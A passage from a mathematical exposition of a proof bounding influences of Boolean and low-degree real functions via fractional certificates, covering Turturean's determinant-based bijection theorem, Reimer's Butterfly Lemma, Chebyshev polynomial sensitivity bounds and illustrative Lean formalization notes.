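Flipping one bit changes the function's value exactly when the other bit is 1, so both influences are $\tfrac12$, and the inequality becomes $\tfrac38 \le \tfrac12$. For the function that equals the first bit, with weight 1 on that bit and 0 on the rest, both sides equal 1, so the factor 4 is the best possible.

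### Wings and the bijection theorem

The proof starts with a statement about rearranging the 1-inputs. A wing at a 1-input $x$ is a set $A$ of bits such that flipping every bit in any subset of $A$ gives a 1-input. The empty set is always a wing.

For each bit $j$, let $b_j$ be the number of 1-inputs that become 0-inputs when bit $j$ flips. These boundary counts are rescaled influences, with $b_j = 2^{n-1} I_j(g)$.

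Now choose a wing $A_x$ at every 1-input $x$. By Turturean's bijection theorem there is a permutation $\tau$ of the 1-inputs with two properties:

- (a) $\tau(x)$ differs from $x$ in every bit of $A_x$.
- (b) For each bit $j$, at most $b_j$ of the 1-inputs $x$ have the same $j$th bit as $\tau(x)$.

The permutation $\tau$ sends each 1-input roughly to its antipode, the input with every bit flipped. If $g$ is 1 everywhere, all $b_j$ are 0, and $\tau$ has to flip every bit of every input. In general, the antipode of a 1-input may be a 0-input, and then $\tau$ has to leave some bits of the 1-input unchanged. Property (b) limits how often $\tau$ leaves each bit unchanged.

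Each property is easy to satisfy without the other. Flipping exactly the bits of the wing satisfies (a), but the resulting map need not be a permutation. For (b), Blanc and colleagues start at a 1-input and go through the bits in order, flipping each bit unless the flip would lead to a 0-input. Each round permutes the 1-inputs, since it only swaps pairs of neighbours. Over all starting 1-inputs, round $j$ therefore reaches every 1-input exactly once and skips the flip at exactly $b_j$ of them.

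This walk doesn't take the wings into account, and repairing it afterwards doesn't work in general. Blanc and colleagues report that some permutations with property (b), even with only three bits, cannot be changed to satisfy (a) without keeping some bit more often. They know of no elementary argument that gives both properties.

In Lean, the theorem could look as follows. As before, this is an illustration and not an excerpt from PSI's repository.

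```lean
def flipSet {n : ℕ} (x : Fin n → Bool) (S : Finset (Fin n)) :
    Fin n → Bool :=
  fun i => if i ∈ S then !x i else x i

abbrev Ones {n : ℕ} (g : (Fin n → Bool) → Bool) := {x // g x = true}

theorem exists_perm {n : ℕ} (g : (Fin n → Bool) → Bool)
    (A : Ones g → Finset (Fin n))
    (hA : ∀ x : Ones g, ∀ S ⊆ A x, g (flipSet x.1 S) = true) :
    ∃ τ : Equiv.Perm (Ones g),
      (∀ x : Ones g, ∀ i ∈ A x, (τ x).1 i ≠ x.1 i) ∧
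      ∀ j, Fintype.card {x : Ones g // (τ x).1 j = x.1 j} ≤
        Fintype.card {x : Ones g // g (flipSet x.1 {j}) = false}
```

`Ones g` is the type of 1-inputs. Each element is a pair made of a string and a proof that $g$ is 1 there, and `x.1` is the string. Whenever the argument moves from $x$ to a flipped string and treats the result as a 1-input, it therefore needs a new proof that $g$ is 1 there. The hypothesis `hA` is the definition of a wing. `Equiv.Perm` is the type of permutations, and the last two lines compare the two counts in property (b).

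### A determinant that counts kept bits

Turturean uses a determinant to find the permutation. He takes one variable $s_i$ for each bit and forms a square matrix $M$ with a row and a column for every 1-input. The entry in row $x$ and column $z$ is the product of the variables $s_i$ over all bits $i$ on which $x$ and $z$ agree.

The determinant of a matrix is a sum over all permutations $\tau$ of its index set. Each $\tau$ contributes the product of the entries $M[x,\tau(x)]$, with a plus or minus sign. For this matrix, the contribution is a monomial (a product of powers of the variables), and the exponent of $s_j$ is the number of 1-inputs $x$ for which $\tau$ keeps the $j$th bit. Property (b) limits this number. So it is enough to find a monomial with small exponents that does not cancel in the sum, because at least one permutation must have produced it.

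The function "first bit equals 1" on two bits shows how this works. Its 1-inputs are $p = (1,1)$ and $q = (1,-1)$. Each agrees with itself in both bits, and the two agree with each other only in the first, so

$$\det M = \det\begin{pmatrix} s_1s_2 & s_1\\ s_1 & s_1s_2\end{pmatrix} = s_1^2s_2^2 - s_1^2.$$

The first term comes from the identity permutation, under which both inputs keep both bits. The term $-s_1^2$ comes from swapping $p$ and $q$, which keeps the first bit twice and the second bit never. The boundary counts are $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 0$, so the swap satisfies (b) with equality. It also satisfies (a) if we choose the wing $\{2\}$ at both inputs. The identity satisfies neither condition. In this example, the good permutation belongs to the monomial of lowest total degree, and the proof shows that it always does.

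The argument requires $\det M \ne 0$, since the zero polynomial has no monomials. Turturean sets every variable to $c = 2^n$. Each diagonal entry becomes $c^n$, while every other entry is at most $c^{n-1}$ because two different inputs differ in at least one bit. Each row has fewer than $c$ off-diagonal entries, so its diagonal entry exceeds their sum. A matrix with this property in every row has non-zero determinant. Blanc and colleagues argue more briefly that only the identity permutation keeps every bit of every input, so no other permutation can cancel its monomial.

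### Why the lowest monomials are small

Fix a bit $j$. The 1-inputs that stay 1-inputs when bit $j$ flips form pairs of neighbours. If there are $e_j$ such pairs, the number of 1-inputs is $2e_j + b_j$.

In each pair, let $x$ be the member whose $j$th bit is 1 and $x^j$ the other. From row $x$ of the matrix, subtract $s_j$ times row $x^j$. In a column $z$ that agrees with $x$ in bit $j$, the entry for $x$ is exactly $s_j$ times the entry for $x^j$, and the difference is 0. In every other column it is the other way round, and the difference is $(1-s_j^2)M[x,z]$. The whole new row is thus divisible by $1-s_j^2$. Taking this factor out of all $e_j$ rows gives

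$$\det M = (1-s_j^2)^{e_j}R_j$$

for some polynomial $R_j$. Each entry of $M$ contains $s_j$ at most once, so the degree of $\det M$ in $s_j$ is at most the number of rows, $2e_j + b_j$. The factor in front accounts for $2e_j$ of this. The degree of $R_j$ in $s_j$ is therefore at most $b_j$.

The monomials of lowest total degree are the same in $\det M$ and in $R_j$, because $(1-s_j^2)^{e_j}$ expands to 1 plus terms of higher degree, and multiplying $R_j$ by those terms only adds monomials of higher degree. So the exponent of $s_j$ is at most $b_j$ in every monomial of lowest degree in $\det M$. Since $\det M$ doesn't depend on which $j$ we fixed, each of these monomials satisfies the bounds for all $j$ at once. In the two-bit example with $j = 2$, the formula is $s_1^2s_2^2 - s_1^2 = (1-s_2^2)(-s_1^2)$, and $R_2 = -s_1^2$ doesn't contain $s_2$.

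A formal proof must justify two details that a reader would pass over. The degree of a product is the sum of the degrees only when the polynomials are nonzero, so $\det M \ne 0$ must be proved first. The row operation also changes many rows at once. Turturean writes it as multiplication by $I - s_jE$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $E$ has a 1 in row $x$ and column $x^j$ for each pair. Since $E^2 = 0$, multiplying by $I + s_jE$ undoes the operation, and no induction over the rows is needed.

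### Bringing in the wings

So far the permutation satisfies only (b). To enforce (a), Turturean forms a second matrix $Q$ from $M$ by replacing an entry with 0 whenever $x$ and $z$ agree in some bit of the wing $A_x$. A permutation that violates (a) contributes 0 to $\det Q$. It remains to show that $\det Q$ has the same lowest monomials as $\det M$.

The subtraction for a single bit generalizes to a whole wing. For all 1-inputs $x$ and $z$,

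$$\sum_{S\subseteq A_x}\Big(\prod_{i\in S}(-s_i)\Big)M[x^S,z] = \prod_{i\in A_x}(1-s_i^2)\;Q[x,z],$$

where $x^S$ is $x$ with the bits in $S$ flipped. The sum splits into one factor for each bit of the wing. A bit on which $x$ and $z$ agree gives $s_i - s_i = 0$, and a bit on which they differ gives $1 - s_i^2$. The rows of $M$ exist only for 1-inputs, so the formula makes sense only if every $x^S$ is a 1-input, which is the definition of a wing. The proof of the bijection theorem uses this property nowhere else.

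The formulas for all entries combine into the matrix equation $PM = UQ$. When every variable is 0, $P$ and $U$ are the identity matrix, so their determinants have constant term 1. As with the powers of $1-s_j^2$, multiplying by these determinants doesn't change the lowest monomials. Hence $\det Q$ has a lowest monomial whose exponents are at most $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Some permutation that satisfies (a) produces this monomial, and that permutation also satisfies (b).

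In the two-bit example, the wing $\{2\}$ at both inputs makes the diagonal entries of the matrix 0, so $\det Q = -s_1^2$, the contribution of the swap.

Blanc and colleagues avoid the calculation with $R_j$ by using the matrix equation twice. To bound the exponent of one variable $s_j$, they choose the wing $\{j\}$ at every 1-input where flipping bit $j$ leads to another 1-input, and the empty wing elsewhere. A permutation that satisfies (a) for these wings can keep bit $j$ only at the remaining $b_j$ inputs. This gives the bound on the exponent, which carries over to $\det M$ because the two determinants have the same minimal monomials. A new formalization that follows this version would not need the degree count or the matrix $E$.

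The argument shows that the permutation exists, but the only way it gives to find it is to try all permutations. This is enough for the Lean proof, which only needs to show that a non-zero sum has a non-zero term. Turturean lists finding a direct combinatorial construction as an open question.

### The determinant inequality

We next use the permutation to derive an inequality about distances. We give each bit $j$ a length $\ell_j > 0$ and take a 1-input $u$ whose antipode $\bar u$ is a 0-input. Let $D(u)$ be the smallest total length of a set of bits outside the wing $A_u$ such that flipping them turns $\bar u$ into a 1-input. Such a set exists because flipping all the bits outside the wing turns $\bar u$ into $u^{A_u}$, which is a 1-input.

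The determinant inequality is

$$\sum_u D(u) \le \sum_{j=1}^n \ell_j\,b_j,$$

where the sum on the left runs over all 1-inputs with a 0-input as antipode. To prove it, apply the bijection theorem with the wings $A_u$ at these inputs and empty wings at all others. The inputs $\tau(u)$ and $\bar u$ differ exactly in the bits that $\tau$ keeps at $u$. By (a), none of these bits belongs to the wing, so they form an allowed route back to the 1-inputs, and their total length is at least $D(u)$. By (b), $\tau$ keeps bit $j$ at most $b_j$ times overall, so the routes together have length at most $\sum_j \ell_j b_j$.

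For the function of Example 2.5, with both lengths equal to 1, the only 1-input is $(1,1)$, and the path back from $(-1,-1)$ has length 2. Both boundary counts are 1, and the inequality becomes $2 \le 2$.

### Certificates at an input and its antipode

The wings have been arbitrary up to this point. Turturean now chooses them with the help of the certificates $\lambda$ at $u$ and $\mu$ at $\bar u$, so that the way back is long. He defines a number $\omega$ and a set $A$ by

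$$\frac{1}{\omega} = \sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\lambda_j\mu_j}{\ell_j}, \qquad A = \{\,j : \ell_j < \omega\mu_j\,\}.$$

The set $A$ contains the bits that are short compared with their weight at the antipode. These bits would make the way back easy, and putting them into the wing blocks them.

First, $A$ is a wing. The numbers $\lambda_j\cdot\omega\mu_j/\ell_j$ add up to 1 over all bits, and the factor $\omega\mu_j/\ell_j$ is greater than 1 for the bits in $A$, so the weights $\lambda_j$ of the bits in $A$ add up to less than 1. Any set of bits that changes the value at $u$ has weight at least 1, so no subset of $A$ changes that value.

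Second, the way back has length at least $\omega$. Suppose it flips a set $G$ of bits outside $A$. The value changes from 0 to 1 along the way, so the weights $\mu_j$ of the bits in $G$ add up to at least 1. Each length $\ell_j$ outside $A$ is at least $\omega\mu_j$, so the lengths of the bits in $G$ add up to at least $\omega$.

Inserting this into the determinant inequality and writing $w_j = 1/\ell_j$ gives the antipodal inequality:

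$$\sum_u\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\lambda^u_j\,\lambda^{\bar u}_j\Big)^{-1} \le \sum_{j=1}^n\frac{b_j}{w_j}.$$

A formal proof must also cover the case where the weights $\lambda_j$ are all 0 on $A$. Multiplying them by factors greater than 1 then doesn't increase their sum, so the strict inequality above fails. Their sum is still less than 1, since it is 0. Turturean treats this case separately.

The definition of $\omega$ also requires its reciprocal to be positive. If no bit had positive weight under both $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the sum would be 0, and since Lean sets $1/0 = 0$, the affected input would silently drop out of the inequality. A lemma by Raghav Kulkarni and Tal rules this out. Take any 1-input $x$ and 0-input $y$, with certificates $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and let $S$ be the set of bits $j$ on which $x$ and $y$ differ and $\lambda_j \le \mu_j$. Flipping the bits of $S$ in $x$ gives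 an input between $x$ and $y$. If its value is 0, then $S$ has weight at least 1 under $\lambda$. If its value is 1, then the remaining bits on which $x$ and $y$ differ have weight at least 1 under $\mu$. Either way, the sum of $\min(\lambda_j, \mu_j)$ over the bits on which $x$ and $y$ differ is at least 1, so some bit has positive weight in both certificates.

### From antipodes to all pairs

A random 1-input and a random 0-input are rarely antipodes. But any two inputs $x$ and $y$ become antipodes if we fix the bits on which they agree and let only the others vary. The inputs that remain form a smaller cube inside the full one, called a subcube, and $x$ and $y$ are antipodes in exactly one subcube. Turturean applies the antipodal inequality to $g$ on every subcube and adds up the results. On the left, each pair appears once. On the right, a bit $j$ counts only in subcubes where it can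 vary. Since $j$ belongs to half of the $2^n$ sets of bits, the total is $2^{n-1}$ times the original boundary count. The result is the all-pairs inequality:

$$\sum_{x:\,g(x)=1}\;\sum_{y:\,g(y)=0}\Big(\sum_{j:\,x_j\ne y_j}w_j\,\lambda^x_j\,\lambda^y_j\Big)^{-1} \le 2^{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{b_j}{w_j}.$$

For Example 2.5 with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, each of the three pairs contributes 1 to the left-hand side, while the right-hand side is $2\cdot(1+1) = 4$.

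The inner sum measures how much the two certificates overlap on the bits that separate $x$ from $y$. Blanc and colleagues explain that the inequality is hard because this sum can be small. Two ordinary certificates with opposite conclusions must share a bit on which $x$ and $y$ differ, since otherwise some input would agree with both. Their overlap is therefore at least 1, and with all $w_j = 1$ the inequality follows from the Poincaré inequality, the classical bound that the influences of $g$ sum to at least $4\Pr[g=1]\Pr[g=0]$. Fractional certificates can overlap much less. For majority on 101 bits, the certificates that put weight $1/51$ on every bit at the all-ones input and at its antipode overlap by only $101/51^2 \approx 0.039$, so this single pair contributes almost 26 to the left-hand side.

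On paper, one would treat a subcube with $k$ free bits as a cube of dimension $k$ and apply the antipodal inequality to it. In Lean, strings of lengths $k$ and $n$ have different types, so this proof would have to translate $g$, the certificates and the boundary counts between them. Turturean avoids this by defining, for a set $F$ of free bits and a fixed string $z$, a function on all $n$ bits that takes the bits in $F$ from its input and the others from $z$. The bits outside $F$ then have no effect, and their certificate weights become 0. Adding over all $z$ counts everything $2^n$ times on both sides, so this factor cancels.

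Blanc and colleagues do these steps in a different order. They first apply the bijection theorem on every subcube, which gives a statement about all pairs and their wings, and then bring in the certificates. In this order, only the wings have to pass to the subcubes.

### Removing the weights

The all-pairs inequality holds for every choice of positive weights $w_j$. It remains to choose weights that yield the two-sided inequality, which does not contain them. Let $v(x) = 1/\|\lambda^x\|_1$, and let $V_1$ and $V_0$ be the sums of $v$ over the 1-inputs and the 0-inputs. Since $b_j = 2^{n-1}I_j(g)$, the right-hand side of the all-pairs inequality is at most $C\sum_j 1/w_j$ with $C = 4^{n-1}\max_j I_j(g)$. It is enough to prove $V_1V_0 \le C$, because dividing by $4^{n-1}$ gives the two-sided inequality.

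Write $s_{xy}$ for the weighted overlap of the certificates at $x$ and $y$. The product $V_1V_0$ is the sum of $v(x)v(y)$ over all pairs. Splitting each term into $v(x)v(y)\sqrt{s_{xy}}$ and $1/\sqrt{s_{xy}}$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(V_1V_0)^2 \le \Big(\sum_{x,y}v(x)^2v(y)^2s_{xy}\Big)\Big(\sum_{x,y}\frac1{s_{xy}}\Big).$$

The all-pairs inequality bounds the second factor by $C\sum_j 1/w_j$. Including in $s_{xy}$ the bits on which $x$ and $y$ agree can only increase the first factor, which then becomes $\sum_j w_jX_jY_j$, where $X_j$ is the sum of $v(x)^2\lambda^x_j$ over the 1-inputs and $Y_j$ is the same sum over the 0-inputs. The $X_j$ add up to $V_1$ because $v(x)^2\|\lambda^x\|_1 = v(x)$, and the $Y_j$ add up to $V_0$ for the same reason.

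Turturean takes $w_j = 1/\sqrt{X_jY_j}$, which minimizes the product of the two sums over $j$. Both sums become $\sum_j\sqrt{X_jY_j}$, and a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the square of this sum by $V_1V_0$. Blanc and colleagues take $w_j = 1/X_j$. The two sums are then $V_0$ and $V_1$, so the second use of Cauchy–Schwarz is unnecessary. Both choices lead to $(V_1V_0)^2 \le C\,V_1V_0$, and dividing by $V_1V_0$ completes the proof.

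Both choices also fail if some $X_j$ is 0, which happens when no certificate at a 1-input gives weight to bit $j$. Lean would accept the formula and return the weight 0, but the all-pairs inequality requires positive weights. Both papers therefore add a small $\varepsilon > 0$ to the denominator and let $\varepsilon$ tend to 0 at the end. Turturean states the whole step as a separate lemma about two families of non-negative vectors, because the proof for real-valued functions applies it to vectors that are not certificates of any Boolean function.

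### Reimer's Butterfly Lemma

Property (a) of the bijection theorem has a history in probability theory. Two events occur disjointly if two separate sets of bits certify them. Jacob van den Berg and Harry Kesten proved in 1985 that, for monotone events, the probability of disjoint occurrence is at most the product of the two probabilities, and they conjectured the same for all events. David Reimer proved the conjecture in 2000, and the core of that proof is the Butterfly Lemma.

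A butterfly in Reimer's sense is a pair of inputs, a tip and a body. Its red set consists of the inputs one can get from the tip by flipping some, all or none of the bits where the tip and body differ. Its yellow set consists of the inputs that differ from the tip in all of these bits. By the lemma, if $k$ butterflies have distinct tips, then at least $k$ inputs lie in both the union of their red sets and the union of their yellow sets.

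Turturean shows that the Butterfly Lemma is equivalent to the bijection theorem without property (b). To derive this version of the theorem from the lemma, we take the butterfly with tip $x$ and body $x^{A_x}$ for each 1-input $x$. The butterfly's red set contains only 1-inputs because $A_x$ is a wing, and a permutation with property (a) must send $x$ to a 1-input in the butterfly's yellow set. By the lemma, any $k$ of these yellow sets together contain at least $k$ 1-inputs, so Hall's theorem on distinct representatives lets us pick a different 1-input for each $x$ from its yellow set.

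So the new part of the bijection theorem is (b), the separate limit for each bit, and this is where the influences enter the proof. Reimer's proof also uses linear algebra, but it assigns vectors over the two-element field to the inputs and shows that the vectors are linearly independent. It involves no polynomials whose exponents could count kept bits. After a change of variables, Turturean's matrix is part of a matrix that Varchenko studied for arrangements of hyperplanes. The determinant of Varchenko's matrix is a product of factors similar to $1-s_j^2$.

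Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth used the Butterfly Lemma to prove what they called the dual inequality. It concerns two sets $X$ and $Y$ of inputs, with an ordinary certificate for each member. For random inputs $x$ and $y$, the probability that $x$ is in $X$, $y$ is in $Y$ and their certificates don't contradict each other is at most the probability that a single random input is in both sets. If $X$ and $Y$ are the 1-inputs and 0-inputs of a Boolean function, a certificate for a member of $X$ always contradicts one for a member of $Y$. Both probabilities are then 0, so the dual inequality itself gives no information about influences.

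The two inequalities are more alike in their proofs than in their statements. Kahn, Saks and Smyth also apply the Butterfly Lemma to antipodes in every subcube, add up the results, and obtain the two wings of a butterfly from the certificates at an input and its antipode. The proof of the antipodal inequality does this with fractional weights, so a wing is no longer simply a certificate's complement and has to be obtained by comparing lengths and weights.

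### Why decision trees are not enough

The older theorem of O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio guarantees a bit with influence at least $4\Pr[g=1]\Pr[g=0]/D$, where $D$ is the worst-case number of queries a deterministic algorithm, or decision tree, needs to compute $g$. Suppose every 1-input has an ordinary certificate of at most $c_1$ bits and every 0-input has one of at most $c_0$ bits. Then a classical bound gives $D \le c_0c_1$, which yields the same estimate as substituting the largest certificate sizes into the two-sided inequality. For fractional certificates, Blanc and colleagues note that the older theorem also gives a worst-case version of the inequality, up to polynomial factors.

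They consider the two-sided inequality new because it averages over inputs instead of taking the worst one. As far as they know, even the version for ordinary certificates is new. Turturean gives an example of how much averaging can matter. Let $g$ be 1 if the first bit is 1 or if all the other $n-1$ bits are 1. At the input where only the first bit is $-1$, every certificate contains the other $n-1$ bits. Because of this one input, both worst-case bounds are at most $1/(n-1)$. All other inputs have certificates of one or two bits, and the two-sided inequality gives a bit with influence at least $\tfrac12 - 2^{-n}$.

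The decision-tree theorem also has an average form, which uses the expected number of queries instead of the maximum and works equally well in this example. But it requires a decision tree that computes $g$ with few queries on average, and the proof of the conjecture does not have one, because the low degree of $f$ provides only certificates.

The average is essential because of how $f$ becomes Boolean. Dividing the weights by $|f(x)-t|$, as described earlier, makes a certificate's cost grow without bound as $f(x)$ approaches $t$. Choosing a better $t$ doesn't always help. If $f$ is the average of $n$ bits, it takes the values $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, so every $t$ between 0 and 1 is within $1/(2n)$ of one of them. Some certificate's cost then grows by a factor of at least $2n$, and a worst-case bound would depend on $n$, which the conjecture rules out. In the two-sided inequality, such an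 input adds very little to an average. Blanc and colleagues point out that a weaker version with median costs would also imply the conjecture, but they don't know a substantially simpler proof of it.

Both averages are necessary too. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed to prove the conjecture with an inequality that takes only one side into account, and both papers refute that inequality with the same type of function. Take 1,024 groups of 10 bits each, and let $g$ be 1 if some group consists entirely of ones. At every 1-input, such a group is a certificate of total weight 10. If small certificates at the 1-inputs were enough, so that $\Pr[g=0]$ could replace the second average in the two-sided inequality, some bit would need influence at least 0.09, but every bit has influence about 0.0007. The difference comes from the 0-inputs, where every certificate has total weight at least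 1,024. At a 0-input, every group contains at least one $-1$, and turning all the $-1$s of any one group into ones changes the value. Each group therefore needs a total weight of at least 1, and the groups share no bits.

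## The certificate bound for low-degree polynomials

By Theorem 6.8 of Turturean's paper, a function of degree at most $d$ with values in $[-1,1]$ has a fractional certificate of cost at most $\pi^2d^2$ at every input. A polynomial of low degree therefore never needs certificates whose cost is as high as at the 0-inputs in the example with 1,024 groups of bits.

### Certificates for real values

When $f$ takes real values, flipping bits can change it by any amount up to 2, so the definition compares the weights with the size of the change. A fractional certificate of $f$ at $x$ is again a list of non-negative weights $a_i$, one for each bit. Whenever flipping a set $S$ of bits turns $x$ into $x^S$, the total weight $a(S)$ of these bits must satisfy

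$$a(S) \ge |f(x^S) - f(x)|.$$

As before, the cost is the sum of all the weights. A weight of 2 on every bit always gives a certificate, but its cost is $2n$. The theorem gives a certificate whose cost is bounded independently of $n$.

The average of $n$ signs, $f(x) = (x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n$, has degree 1. Flipping the bits in $S$ changes it by at most $2|S|/n$, so giving each bit weight $2/n$ forms a certificate of total weight 2. No certificate has a smaller total weight, because flipping a single bit changes the average by exactly $2/n$, and each weight must be at least that large. Ordinary certificates are much larger for this function. Lovett and Zhang (2022) point out in *Fractional certificates for bounded functions* that fixing the average to within a small constant takes a constant fraction of the $n$ bits.

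A block is a set of bits that we flip together. A certificate must give each block at least as much weight as the change that flipping it causes. Disjoint blocks have no bits in common, so the certificate's total weight is at least the sum of their changes. Turturean bounds such sums from above, first for single bits and then for blocks that may overlap. Linear programming duality turns the result into a certificate.

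### Markov's inequality and Chebyshev polynomials

A polynomial in one variable that stays between $-1$ and 1 on an interval can't be too steep there. By Markov's inequality for derivatives (not the probability inequality used earlier), if $q$ has degree at most $D$ and $|q(t)| \le 1$ for all $t$ in $[-1,1]$, then $|q'(t)| \le D^2$ on the whole interval. Turturean needs the bound only at the endpoint $t = 1$, and that case has a short proof.

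The proof compares $q$ with a Chebyshev polynomial. These polynomials are defined by $T_0(t) = 1$, $T_1(t) = t$, and $T_{k+1}(t) = 2t\,T_k(t) - T_{k-1}(t)$, so $T_2(t) = 2t^2 - 1$ and $T_3(t) = 4t^3 - 3t$. They satisfy $T_k(\cos\theta) = \cos(k\theta)$, so $T_k$ oscillates between $-1$ and $1$ on $[-1,1]$, and its slope at $1$ is $k^2$.

Take the $D+1$ points $\cos(k\pi/D)$ for $k = 0, \dots, D$. The values of $q$ at these points determine $q$, and its slope at 1 is a fixed linear combination of them. For $D = 2$ the points are 1, 0 and $-1$, and

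$$q'(1) = \tfrac32\,q(1) - 2\,q(0) + \tfrac12\,q(-1).$$

The coefficients alternate in sign for every $D$, and the values of $T_D$ in the combination alternate between 1 and $-1$. So no polynomial with values in $[-1,1]$ can make the combination larger than $T_D$ does. For $T_D$, the combination equals $D^2$, which in the example is $\tfrac32 + 2 + \tfrac12 = 4$.

### The sensitivity lemma

Now let $G$ be a function of $k$ signs with degree at most $D$ and values in $[-1,1]$. Write $\mathbf 1$ for the all-ones input and $\mathbf 1^b$ for the same input with sign $b$ flipped. The sensitivity lemma is

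$$\sum_{b=1}^k|G(\mathbf 1) - G(\mathbf 1^b)| \le 4D^2.$$

$G$ is defined only at the corners of the cube, so taking a slope requires extending $G$ to the points between them. Turturean does this by replacing the signs in the Fourier expansion of $G$ with real numbers. The extension's value at a point $u$ of the solid cube $[-1,1]^k$ is the average of $G$ over independent random signs with means $u_1, \dots, u_k$, so it also lies in $[-1,1]$.

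Choose any set $R$ of positions and set the variables in $R$ to $1-s$ and all others to 1. The extension becomes a polynomial in $s$,

$$\varphi(s) = \sum_U\hat G(U)\,(1-s)^{|U\cap R|},$$

of degree at most $D$. As $s$ runs from 0 to 2, the point stays in the solid cube, so $|\varphi(s)| \le 1$ and Markov's inequality gives $|\varphi'(0)| \le D^2$.

Flipping sign $b$ negates exactly the terms that contain $b$, so $G(\mathbf 1) - G(\mathbf 1^b)$ is twice the sum of their coefficients. In the sum of these differences over all $b$ in $R$, the coefficient of $U$ appears $2|U\cap R|$ times, and the total is $-2\varphi'(0)$. The signed changes over any set $R$ therefore add up to at most $2D^2$ in absolute value. This bound applies separately to the positions with non-negative changes and to those with negative changes, so the absolute values of all the changes add up to at most $4D^2$.

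### Blocks that overlap

The lemma applies to disjoint blocks $S_1, \dots, S_k$ after a substitution. For a fixed input $x$, each block gets a new sign $w_b$, and $x_iw_b$ replaces $x_i$ for every $i$ in $S_b$. Flipping $w_b$ then flips the whole block, and the degree does not rise, so the changes from disjoint blocks add up to at most $4d^2$.

But disjoint blocks do not always give the exact minimum total weight. Take the majority of three signs at the input $(1,1,1)$. Flipping any two signs changes the value by 2, so each pair needs total weight at least 2. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts each sign twice, so the total weight is at least 3, and giving each sign weight 1 achieves this. Any two pairs overlap, so disjoint blocks give a lower bound of only 2. To get 3, we have to count each pair with coefficient one half.

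Suppose each bit lies in at most $N$ blocks. If we multiply $x_i$ by the new signs of all its blocks, the degree can grow to $dN$ and the bound to $4d^2N^2$. The averaging below lets us divide by $N$, but the resulting bound, $4d^2N$, still grows with $N$.

Chebyshev polynomials do the same job with a degree of about $\sqrt N$. Let $c_i(w)$ be the number of blocks containing bit $i$ whose new sign is $-1$. The factor in front of $x_i$ has to be 1 when $c_i = 0$ and $-1$ when $c_i = 1$. For larger counts, any value in $[-1,1]$ will do, because the sensitivity lemma flips only one new sign at a time. Turturean uses the factor

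$$\theta_i(w) = T_m\big(1 - (1-\cos(\pi/m))\,c_i(w)\big), \qquad\text{where } N\,(1-\cos(\pi/m)) \le 2.$$

The factor is $T_m(1) = 1$ when no block is flipped and $T_m(\cos(\pi/m)) = \cos\pi = -1$ when one is. The condition on $m$ keeps the argument of $T_m$ in $[-1,1]$ for any number of flipped blocks up to $N$. For $N = 4$ we can take $m = 3$, and the factor is $1, -1, 0, 1, -1$ as the number of flipped blocks goes from 0 to 4. For $N = 100$, degree 16 is enough.

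Let $G(w)$ be the extended $f$ at the point with coordinates $x_i\theta_i(w)$. It has degree at most $dm$ and values in $[-1,1]$. It equals $f(x)$ when all new signs are 1, and $f(x^{S_b})$ when only $w_b$ is $-1$. The sensitivity lemma gives the block inequality:

$$\sum_{b=1}^k|f(x) - f(x^{S_b})| \le 4d^2m^2.$$

Turturean assumes $m \ge 1$ here, and a Lean version can't drop this assumption. Lean evaluates $\pi/0$ as 0, so for $m = 0$ the condition on $N$ would hold automatically, the right-hand side would be 0, and the lemma would be false for every non-constant function.

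With each single bit as a block and $N = m = 1$, the block inequality becomes Corollary 6.10:

$$\sum_{j=1}^n|f(x) - f(x^j)| \le 4d^2 \qquad\text{at every input } x.$$

Averaging over $x$ shows that the sum over all bits of the mean absolute increment, the average absolute change when a bit flips, is also at most $4d^2$. Aaronson and Ambainis had asked whether some polynomial in the degree bounds this sum. Bačkurs and Bavarian proved that one does, and Filmus, Hatami, Keller and Lifshitz improved the bound to $2d^2$. The main theorem uses the corollary alongside the certificates. A certificate of cost $\pi^2d^2$ already bounds the same sum by $\pi^2d^2$, but $4d^2$ is less than half of that.

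### From lists of blocks to packings

A fractional packing assigns a weight $\kappa_S \ge 0$ to each set $S$ of bits so that, for every bit, the sets containing it have total weight at most 1. The weights in the majority example, one half on each of the three pairs, form a fractional packing. The value of a fractional packing at $x$ is the weighted sum of the changes, $\sum_S\kappa_S|f(x)-f(x^S)|$, which is $3\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2 = 3$ in the example.

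To bound the value of any packing, choose a large whole number $M$ and write a list in which each set $S$ appears $M^2\kappa_S$ times, rounded down. Every bit then lies in at most $N = M^2$ blocks of the list. The smallest whole number $m \ge \pi M/2$ satisfies the condition of the block inequality, because $1-\cos\theta \le \theta^2/2$. The changes over the whole list add up to at most

$$4d^2m^2 \le d^2(\pi M+2)^2.$$

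Dividing by $M^2$ and letting $M$ go to infinity gives $\pi^2d^2$. Rounding drops less than one copy of each set, so its effect disappears in the limit. The $\pi$ in the main theorem comes from this step.

### From packings to a certificate

No packing has a value above the cost of any certificate at the same input. If $a$ is a certificate, then

$$\sum_S\kappa_S|f(x)-f(x^S)| \le \sum_S\kappa_S\,a(S) = \sum_i a_i\sum_{S\ni i}\kappa_S \le \sum_i a_i.$$

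We also need the converse, that if no packing has a value above $K$, then some certificate has cost at most $K$. This is a case of linear programming duality. Turturean proves it by separating a convex set from the non-negative orthant, the set of vectors without negative entries.

Let $t_S = |f(x)-f(x^S)|$. Each choice of weights $a_i \ge 0$ with total at most $K$ gives a vector with entries $a(S) - t_S$, one for each of the $2^n$ sets $S$. The allowed weights form a compact convex set, and the entries are affine in the weights, so the vectors also form a compact convex set $C$. The weights are a certificate exactly when their vector lies in the nonnegative orthant.

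Suppose that no vector of $C$ does. By compactness, $C$ has a point $y$ nearest to the orthant. Let $\kappa_S$ be the amount by which $y_S$ falls below 0, or 0 if $y_S$ is not negative. If some $v$ in $C$ had a larger sum $\sum_S\kappa_Sv_S$ than $y$, a small step from $y$ towards $v$ would lead closer to the orthant without leaving $C$, because $C$ is convex. So $\sum_S\kappa_Sv_S \le \sum_S\kappa_Sy_S = -\sum_S\kappa_S^2 < 0$ for every $v$ in $C$. In terms of the weights, this means

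$$\sum_i a_i\sigma_i < \sum_S\kappa_St_S, \qquad\text{where } \sigma_i = \sum_{S\ni i}\kappa_S,$$

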